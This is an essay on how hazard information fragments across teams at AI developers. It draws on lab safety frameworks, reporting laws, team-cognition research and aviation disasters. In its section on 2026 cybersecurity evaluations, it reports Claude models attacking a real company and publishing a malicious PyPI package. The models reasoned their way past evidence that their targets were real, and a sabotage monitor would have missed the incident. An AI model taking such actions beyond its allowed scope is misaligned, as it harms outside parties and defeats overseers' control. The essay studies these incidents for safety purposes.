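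OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides risk management by stage. Staff contain models during research, test and monitor them once employees start using them, and guard against misuse after release. But a hazard found at one stage can recur at another. A model that probes the network in a research test may do the same on a customer's network, so the deployment team needs the researcher's finding. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes using structured scorecards at several stages to rank risks. Scorecards make models easy to compare, but they cover only the risks their designers thought of.

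### The official route

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model abilities require which safeguards and who decides. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds, or levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and require somebody to judge whether a model has reached them.

Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive both the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Then they send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and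 to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

Sending staff criticism to Anthropic's directors is a good idea. The Challenger engineers' final objections never reached the other sites. But Anthropic's directors normally read the criticism after the decision has been made. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose (marginal risk).

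The reports are also slow. Each one describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so if a safeguard changed the day after that date, the public might first read about it in the next report, about seven months later. Anthropic promises faster updates for models that are significantly more capable or risky than those it has already analysed, but not for every change to its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is more than 80 pages long. It includes a section on the review that takes place before employees start using a new model, and another in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment.

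OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The advisory group is the obvious place to combine information from different departments, but each member can contribute only what their own staff have told them.

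The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses tests that should give early warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level". Once a model reaches such a level, staff write a safety case, which an internal governance body must accept before general release. This version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

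| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Risk Reports, plus system cards for new models | Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports | Safety cases for models that reach a critical level |
| Who reviews them | Colleagues and usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | The governance body |
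| What the board sees | The report, the decision and staff criticism, usually after approval | A board committee oversees decisions | Not described |

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) five times between February and July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The February rewrite separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made no unconditional promise about the industry-wide measures.

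Two smaller changes probably matter more for hazard information. In April the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised it to at least 200 employees. Everyone else with clearance gets a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says it made this change because some facts are very sensitive and the company is growing. The drawback is that fewer people can compare the full report with what they know from their own work.

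OpenAI's framework is older, and the company was working on a replacement by August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it strengthened its safeguards. The following month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run on a frontier model. A written review would then take place during training, while a team could still change the model easily.

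In September OpenAI also set up a route for reporting misbehaviour by its models. According to Fried and Sabin, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those that involve other companies, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose a case can take it to senior leaders.

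The earliest of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day had happened the previous October. The delay could mean that nobody noticed the incident for months, or that people noticed but had nowhere to report it. The new reporting route helps only in the second case.

### From a notebook to a system card

An invented example shows how these routes can affect information. A tester gives a new model 40 two-hour attempts at breaking into a practice network, and it succeeds six times. In eleven of the failed attempts, the model was still making progress when time ran out, so the tester runs those again with a ten-hour limit, and five succeed. The tester also records in a notebook that the model reached a software server outside the exercise in two of the attempts, and that the tested copy dates from 9 May, partway through training.

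The first handover is from the notebook to the evaluation team's results database. The database has a field for success under standard conditions, so the tester enters 6 out of 40, or 15%. Counting the longer attempts would give 11 out of 40, or 27.5%, but the comparison with earlier models would be unfair because nobody gave them ten hours. The tester puts the reruns in a comment. The tester also mentions the server in a chat message to an infrastructure engineer, who means to look into it.

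Next, a colleague writes the capability report, using the results of thirty different tests. The colleague writes that the model succeeded in 15% of attempts and that longer runs "might" improve its performance, which reduces five observed successes to a possibility. The colleague leaves out the server because the report is about how well the model can attack a network, and the stray connection seems to be a problem with the test.

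The advisory group then reads the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. The summary places the model below the threshold, with moderate confidence. Members can question the reasoning, but they cannot ask about reruns they don't know about. NASA's shuttle reviewers also could not ask about information they had not been given.

The group sends the company's leaders a one-page recommendation to release the model with the existing safeguards. The recommendation leaves out "moderate confidence" because the leaders have to say yes or no.

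The deployment team hears that the model is below the threshold and cleared for release. Nobody on the team knows that the model did best when it had ten hours, and they are about to launch a feature that lets customers leave it working overnight.

Finally, the company publishes a system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests. Lawyers, security staff and communications staff edit the draft and remove details that could help attackers or competitors. The published card states that the model "improved on network exercises but remained below the threshold". The released model had three more weeks of training after 9 May, but most readers will assume the result describes the model they are using.

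Everyone in this story had a decent reason for what they left out, and everything they wrote was true, so asking them to be more honest would not have helped. The deployment team needed to know the conditions under which the result held. The most useful rule would have been to include those conditions with the number at every handover.

Some of these steps have happened in practice. On the web page for its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) describes lapses during the policy's first year. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason in writing or make several attempts and keep the best one. An internal report disclosed these gaps, so the caveat was passed on at least once. Anthropic thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low.

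Rewording is easy to find too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Under the framework, a model can meet that threshold by developing working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. The announcement's plainer description leaves out the severity levels and refers only to well-protected systems. OpenAI presumably simplified the wording to help ordinary readers, and the announcement links to further material on the framework. But someone who read only the announcement would have a slightly different idea of what the testers had found.

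### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to say who is responsible for overseeing and managing each serious risk, and who checks that work. It also requires them to remind staff of their whistleblowing policy every year and bars them from retaliating against people who report concerns to the authorities.

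Signatories must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a case that fits none of these categories neatly, in which AI agents filled a disused wiki with posts. Misbehaviour that causes no security breach or measurable harm can still be a useful warning, but the deadlines mostly don't cover it.

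The deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. If three teams each hold part of the evidence, the company may not realise for some time that it has anything to report. A lab with poor internal communication can therefore meet every deadline without fulfilling the rule's purpose.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, even if no one has been harmed, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.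 Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

The Californian law requires large developers to give some employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers inside the company. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. The requirement covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator would probably qualify, but the engineer replacing a firewall in the weekend test, who knew the most important fact, might not.

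OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors. For reports of misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. The review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which suits most warnings because they do not accuse anyone. But the policy gives no deadline for acknowledging a safety concern or completing the review.

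Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the scaling policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. The board gets an update every quarter, and is told promptly if a report turns out to be true and involves a material safety risk. In early 2026 Anthropic also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

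Neither company's channel would help the tester with the notebook much, because the tester has no complaint about anyone, has seen no rule broken, and has already told colleagues what happened. People use a protected channel when they recognise a danger and think others are mishandling it. When information is fragmented, usually nobody has recognised the danger yet, so ordinary reports and conversations matter more, and the law regulates these only loosely.

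### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can find it hard to establish even which teams exist. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over the group that assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the group in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that it still existed. Such a reorganisation could break many informal links between people without any change to the written framework.

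Independent ratings have the same limitation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks outside experts to grade the companies. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The experts used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so they could judge whether a company had a sensible policy and was willing to disclose it. A lab where staff talk freely but publish little would get a poor grade, and one with an excellent policy that everybody ignores might do well.

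AIWI, a group that advises whistleblowers in AI companies, suggests that employees look at how reporting works in practice, including how the company treated people who spoke up before, whether it measures how well its reporting system works, and how independent the people who run the system are from management. The number of reports and how long each took to decide would be especially useful to researchers.

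Reviewers with access to private material can see much more. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, a private version of its August report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The disagreement was about how to interpret the evidence, and someone who read only the public report would have struggled to know that another interpretation was possible.

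Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because the system card is about one model, while the statement to investors is about the progress Anthropic expects from future models. An employee or regulator who saw only one of the two documents could easily get the wrong idea. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold.

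These reviews still start from a report that somebody has already written. The arrangements OpenAI announced in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* might let reviewers hear directly from the people who found a hazard. The arrangements place assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company, and the published protocols provide for discussions with employees. An assessor could pick one finding and go through the final report with the tester who made it to see what is missing.

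## Do teams need the same picture of a hazard?

The tester with the notebook and the deployment team could each have spotted the danger if they had known a little more about the other's job. But no lab can teach everyone everything, so it has to decide what everyone should know and what to leave to specialists. Psychologists have studied a version of this question since about 1990, mostly in small teams.

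### Knowing the same things, or knowing who knows

In 1990 Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas pointed out that expert teams can often coordinate without talking. In 1993, with Sharolyn Converse, they attributed this to shared mental models. A shared mental model is knowledge that team members share and use to explain what is happening in a task, predict what will happen next, and adjust to the task and to one another.

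Such a model can cover the equipment, the task, the team, or how its members interact. In the weekend test, the equipment model would include which machines can reach the internet, and the task model would include what should end the test early. The team model covers what colleagues know and are good at, and the interaction model covers who passes information to whom, and how. Researchers now usually merge these four into two, knowledge of the task and knowledge of the team.

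Lim and Klein (2006) write that theorists expect shared mental models to help teammates anticipate each other when time is short and they have little chance to talk. That would be useful on a flight deck, but teams at AI labs often have days to talk and may not realise there is anything to discuss. Evidence that shared mental models help people coordinate without talking is therefore only indirect evidence that they help people speak up.

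Teammates can also agree and be wrong. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) separates the similarity of mental models, or how closely teammates' models match one another, from their accuracy, or how closely they match a correct model, such as an expert's. Two engineers who both think the firewall is shut have similar models, but inaccurate ones if it is open.

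The psychologist Daniel Wegner's idea of transactive memory (1987) puts less weight on shared knowledge. In a transactive memory system, each person knows some things well and knows who knows the rest. An evaluator need not understand firewalls if they know which colleague manages the firewalls, can reach that colleague and trust the answers they get. Other researchers later used the idea to explain why teams that had trained together outperformed teams whose members had trained separately.

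This arrangement takes much less effort in a company of specialists, but it only works when somebody thinks to ask. The evaluator in the weekend test could have had a perfect directory of the company and still not called the infrastructure team, because nothing suggested that the network might be open.

### Do teams with better shared knowledge perform better?

Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000), in *The Influence Of Shared Mental Models On Team Process And Performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how closely various concepts were related to one another. A program turned each student's ratings into a network of concepts and measured how similar the partners' networks were. Pairs with more similar networks, about either the task or the team, went on to work together better and perform better.

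Better teamwork accounted for the whole link between agreement and performance. That fits the theory, since thinking alike should help only if it changes what people do. But Mathieu and colleagues measured how similar the students' mental models were and did not assign the models, so more able or motivated pairs may have learned the task faster and also flown better.

In a separate study, Mathieu et al. looked at 43 teams of US Navy air traffic controllers, 422 people in all, who worked in towers on land. Teams that shared a picture of the task were more effective. Sharing a picture of the team predicted effectiveness only in combination with a shared picture of the task. If the same holds in a lab, introducing evaluators to infrastructure engineers will do little unless they also learn something about each other's work.

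DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of this kind. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, then repeated the analysis with 128. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for measurement error. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

| | Link to teamwork, 2010 | Link to teamwork, 2017 | Link to performance, 2010 | Link to performance, 2017 |
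|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mental models | .29 | .32 | .32 | .39 |
| Transactive memory | .62 | .44 | .44 | .29 |

In 2017, the correlation between both kinds of knowledge together and performance was .35, so team knowledge was associated with about 12% of the variation in performance (.35 squared). Some of that overlaps with how well members work together and how attached they feel to the team. After the researchers controlled for both, team knowledge explained a further 5% of the variation, which is useful but modest.

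The two analyses reach different conclusions about which kind of knowledge matters more for performance. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and scattered, so members now depend more on a common understanding. That could be right, but the change looks rather abrupt. Assuming the older studies went into the update unchanged, the average uncorrected correlation between transactive memory and performance was only about .17 in the newer studies, compared with .37 in the older ones. Different methods or different kinds of team could explain such a drop at least as well as a change in working life. Only four of the original 65 studies examined both kinds of knowledge, so most of the comparison is between different teams doing different tasks. This evidence does not give a lab good reason to choose one kind of knowledge over the other.

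DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also found that the accuracy of teammates' mental models predicted performance only slightly better than their similarity did, with correlations of .34 and .30. This is surprising, because agreeing on a falsehood ought to harm performance. Perhaps teams in these studies seldom shared a serious mistake, since researchers usually teach every participant the same correct facts about a simulation.

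The figures for project teams, such as engineering and research groups, are probably the most relevant to AI developers. In these teams, shared models (.52) and transactive memory (.54) were both strongly linked to performance, but the figure for shared models comes from only three results covering 100 teams.

### Seven reasons against four

Unlike such correlations, experiments on hidden profiles show how a well-meaning group can fail to use what its members know. A hidden profile is a decision in which people can identify the best choice only by pooling facts that they hold separately.

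*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates the problem with three people, seven reasons for one choice and four for another. The same numbers fit the weekend test, where an evaluator, an infrastructure engineer and an operations manager meet to decide whether to go ahead. All three know four reasons to do so: the machines are free, the release date is close, the test code is ready, and earlier tests went smoothly. They also all know one reason to wait, that the model is new.

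Each of them knows two more reasons to wait. The evaluator has seen the model retry blocked addresses, and do so more often in long runs. The engineer knows about the open route and that the network log has stopped recording. The manager knows that nobody will be watching the machines and that the person on call will be on a plane.

| | Evaluator | Engineer | Manager | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
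| Reasons to go ahead | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reasons to wait | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Better choice, if all reasons count equally | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead | Wait |

All three people arrive in favour of going ahead, but each would change their mind after hearing all the facts. People rarely mention everything they know, though. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know. A fact known to all three then has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of being mentioned, while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. On average, 2.6 reasons to go ahead and 2.5 reasons to wait will come up in the meeting. Each person will hear roughly one new reason to wait and leave with about four reasons on each side, so the group is almost as likely to choose one option as the other.

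Stasser and Titus expected real discussions to go worse than this, because people also tend to remember and argue for whatever supports the choice they already prefer. They tested this by asking groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of both. In some groups, every student received all the information. In others, the four students had all the information between them, but each saw only two of A's good points and all four of A's bad points, along with all four of B's good points and only one of B's bad points.

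Groups of students chose candidate A 83% of the time when every member had all the information, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When the information was spread among members, groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. What the students remembered about the candidates afterwards suggested that discussion had mostly preserved their distorted impressions.

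*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that most groups picked the inferior option even though their members had the same preferences and could earn money for choosing well, so selfishness does not explain the result.

*'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarises the later research. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years and found that groups made better decisions when they brought out more of the facts that members held separately (a correlation of .56). The share of discussion spent on such facts was less strongly correlated with decision quality (.25). This makes sense, since a team can spend an hour discussing the evaluator's strange transcripts without anyone mentioning the firewall. For teams more broadly, *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) gives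 a correlation of .42 between information sharing and performance.

Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of groups would choose wrongly even after exchanging every fact, because people judge new information by whether it supports what they already prefer. The order of discussion also seems to matter. In one experiment, 40% of groups found the best answer when members exchanged facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they stated their preferences first.

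A committee that reads "below the threshold" at the top of a report, and the test conditions further down, starts with the preference. Putting the conditions first would take almost no effort. But nobody seems to have tested whether the order affects safety committees, which, unlike student groups, have weeks to think and experience of the subject.

Other attempts to help groups had mixed results. Changing the group's size or making it answer to an outside audience did not help. Assigning each member a candidate to argue for brought out more facts but did not improve decisions. Groups brought out more facts and made better decisions when the researchers made it clearer who knew what. This is some of the best evidence for transactive memory because the researchers made the change deliberately. Having a member who really disagreed with the others also helped, but appointing someone to disagree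 is less reliable. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a devil's advocate improved decisions but increased personal friction, while Kroll and colleagues cite research that found little effect when the dissent was not authentic.

### From one table to a whole company

The students in a hidden-profile experiment sit together, know they have a decision to make, and have all the information they need between them. Departments have none of these advantages. The engineer replacing the firewall may not be at the meeting, in which case even a good discussion won't reveal the open route. But employees can write things down, look them up and come back the next day. Real facts also vary in how persuasive they are, and one alarming fact may change everybody's mind. The experiments show that scattered facts can mislead sensible people, but a lab can't use them to estimate how often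 this will happen.

The research on shared mental models has a different limitation, which is that it studied performance within teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found nearly the same link between shared models and performance in workplaces as in laboratories, but "performance" usually meant a score in a simulation or a manager's rating. A team can do very well on either while failing to warn another department about a hazard. Wang and colleagues studied that kind of communication but did not measure mental models.

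DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that people in cross-functional teams probably need to know their own subject and whom to consult more than they need to know the same things. The argument seems stronger for departments, where teaching everyone everything takes more effort. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a later meta-analysis, adds that shared knowledge matters most when a team's membership, leadership, structure or technology does little to support performance. A lab with clear ownership of each hazard and well-kept records may therefore need its staff to remember less of this knowledge.

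### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. During development it extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move part of the tail about four times as far and a single sensor reading was enough to trigger it.

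The description of the hazard did not keep up with the design. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, examined how the Federal Aviation Administration had approved the aircraft. The agency had known about MCAS, but the panel found that separate groups had received the information in fragments, which made it difficult for anyone to see what the function could do as a whole. In 2020 the US House transport committee reported that officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing how much Boeing had expanded it. Most pilots learned of MCAS only after the first crash.

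The committee also described a 2012 Boeing simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Safety assessments normally assumed that a pilot would respond within about four seconds. Boeing did not report this result to the regulator.

The officials who approved the manual knew whom to ask about MCAS, but they thought they already had the answer, which had once been right. A good transactive memory would therefore not have helped them. The people who changed the function needed to know which decisions depended on the old description. Engineers can know this only if they have some understanding of how regulators and pilots use their documents, so the case is a fairly good argument for a shared model of how the work fits together.

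The argument has limits, because an engineer who understands exactly what the regulator needs to know can use that understanding to withhold it. Some people at Boeing had reasons not to share. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for suppressing many safety activities. They say Boeing pointed regulators to the good record of a similar system on a military tanker, although the airliner's version had important differences that pilots did not hear about.

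### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

Somebody at the 737 MAX's regulator could at least have compared the old description with a newer one. In 2026 Anthropic discovered a hazard on which all the descriptions agreed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had built to test how well Claude could break into computers. Each exercise gave the model a fictional company to attack and a piece of secret information to find. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Neither company knew this, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between them.

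Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

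In the terms of the team research, Anthropic and Irregular had very similar but inaccurate mental models of the test. Comparing the records with one another would not have revealed the hazard, as with NASA's assessments of the shuttle boosters. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every possible route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

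Anthropic made the discovery only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs, found signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The evidence had been in its files for months, but apparently nobody had a reason to look for it.

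The model also had evidence that the systems around it were real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received from those systems, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In 72%, it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real.

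The gap resembles one seen in hidden-profile experiments, where people interpret each new fact in light of what they already favour. A language model is not a committee, so the resemblance proves nothing about how people reason, but the incident does show that a false belief can survive a lot of contrary evidence if the evidence arrives piece by piece. The belief can also spread. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed this incident because the reasoning led it, too, to classify everything as simulated.

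Correcting the model's belief did not necessarily change its behaviour. Anthropic added hints that the system was real and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it continued to act outside the exercise about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. So a warning that leaves room for a harmless explanation may change what the recipient says but not what they do. People probably do this too, judging by the shuttle engineers who kept finding local causes for booster damage.

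Anthropic changed its explanation too. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that two models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and that the behaviour had been reckless. Anyone at the company or elsewhere who read only the July account now has an outdated description of the hazard, as did the officials who approved the pilots' manual.

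### What a lab needs in common

The evidence supports a small common picture of a hazard rather than a complete one. Everyone who works on a test or a release should know what the model can reach, what it is allowed to do, who can stop it, and under what conditions the main results hold. They should also agree on what words such as "isolated" and "simulated" mean. An evaluator who sees a model retrying blocked addresses then has a reason to ask about the network, and an engineer replacing the firewall has a reason to tell the evaluator.

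Most other knowledge can stay with specialists. If a model breaks into a practice network during testing, the deployment team needs to know which tester to ask about the results. It does not need to know how the model broke in, and there are good security reasons for not telling it. The list of who knows what has to be current, which is difficult in companies that often reorganise. An out-of-date list may be worse than none if it leads people to assume that someone is still looking after a hazard.

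Someone also needs to check each part of the common picture against the facts, because people who share a belief find it hard to notice that it is false. If a test is meant to be isolated, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from the test machine before every run. Anthropic's experiment with the fresh copies suggests a second check, in which a reviewer who does not know that the test is supposed to be a simulation reads parts of a transcript and says what the model seems to be connected to.

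## Do extra channels make a warning more likely to arrive?

High-reliability theory predicts that organisations lose fewer warnings when they have redundant channels, meaning several routes by which the same warning can reach the person who must act. For example, a reviewer who reads a transcript without knowing that the lab regards the test as a simulation gives the lab a second chance to notice a real target. Each extra route lowers the chance of losing a warning if the routes fail independently, but in practice they often fail together.

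### Duplication and overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau begins his defence of duplication, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), with an emergency landing. His plane had a damaged rudder, and the pilot told him afterwards that other features of the aircraft had made up for it. Landau thought airliners were dependable because so many of their parts could do one another's work. Many administrators regarded this kind of duplication in a government department as waste.

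Landau took his mathematics from John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. As Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option*, von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave. The whole system could then be more reliable than any of its parts. Landau also liked how few spare parts were needed. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), he points out that reliability grows much faster than the number of spare parts. If a part fails one time in ten, two independent copies both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand.

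Landau also believed that an organisation with the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors, according to another extract in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). In the weekend test, someone with only the firewall ticket has nothing to compare it with. If they also had a network log that showed traffic leaving the building, they would at least know that one of the two records was wrong.

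Rochlin and colleagues distinguish duplication, in which two units do the same job, from overlap, in which their jobs partly coincide. An aircraft carrier has little room for spare departments, so the Navy used duplication and overlap only to some extent, for example to check weapons loading. It relied more on officers and senior sailors who could take over other people's tasks in an emergency. To a lesser degree, it kept units working below capacity so that they could take over from one that failed. In the room where officers would direct a battle, several people were "just watching" what others did.

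The landing cables had another safeguard besides the many people who listened to the settings. The four engines that controlled the cables stood in separate compartments, where separate teams set them by hand, so a mistake that affected all four could come only from the tower, which had its own checks. Experienced sailors guessed from memory that perhaps six or seven serious setting errors had occurred in the whole American fleet in twenty years. Even if they had forgotten half of the errors, the rate would be very low.

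### What a second route is worth

The tester with the notebook has found that the model does better in long runs, and this finding has to be passed on at four handovers: into the results database, the capability report, the advisory group's recommendation and the deployment team's briefing. Suppose staff pass it on nine times out of ten at each handover. The probability that it gets through all four is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the lab would lose about a third of such findings.

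Suppose a second chain of four handovers carries the same fact through different people. Each chain fails about 34% of the time. If the failures are independent, both chains fail about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34), so the fact arrives about 88% of the time. To do as well with a single chain, the lab would have to raise the reliability of every handover from 90% to about 97%.

The same number of people can do better if they share what they know at each step. If there are two people at each handover and either can pass the fact to both people at the next, a handover loses the fact only when both forget it, which happens 1% of the time. The chance of the fact getting through all four handovers is then 0.99 to the power of 4, or 96%. Two separate chains do worse because a chain that has lost the fact never gets it back. The carrier's shared radio circuits resemble the better arrangement, since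 a listener can correct an omission before the next step.

Extra channels also make a single urgent message more likely to arrive. An evaluator might file a report, phone the person on duty and trigger an automatic alert. If each channel fails to deliver 20% of warnings, independently of the others, all three fail on the same warning only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

This assumes that somebody will act on a warning from any one channel. Von Neumann's majority vote would be a poor rule here, because often only one person has seen the danger. A manager who waited for two of the three channels to agree would miss about 10% of real warnings. But acting on every warning means responding to more false alarms. If each channel gives a false alarm on 5% of quiet days, at least one of the three will do so on 14% of them, and at least two on fewer than 1%. An organisation that adds channels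 therefore needs people with time to check the extra false alarms, or staff will start applying the majority rule without admitting it.

### When channels fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards or channels at once. Suppose again that each of the three channels misses 20 warnings in every 100, but that four of those misses have a cause that blocks all three channels, such as everyone who could respond being on the same flight. Extra channels don't help with those four warnings. Each channel also misses 16 of the other 96, or one in six. If these misses are independent, all three channels miss 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6 of the 96, which is about 0.4 warnings. In total, about 4.4 warnings in 100 reach nobody, more than five times the 0.8 expected if all misses were independent.

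A fourth channel would reduce the figure only to about 4.1, and no number of channels could bring it below 4. Making the shared cause half as likely would reduce the figure to about 2.5. The lab would do better to find out what its existing channels have in common than to add another.

Downer describes several ways engineers have overlooked such causes. In June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean because the plane had flown into volcanic ash. They restarted after the plane glided out of the cloud. In 1996, the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket had to process a number too large for its software. It shut down and handed control to an identical backup, which shut down milliseconds later for the same reason. The Boeing 737's rudder controls included a backup part that did so little in normal use that it could fail unnoticed.

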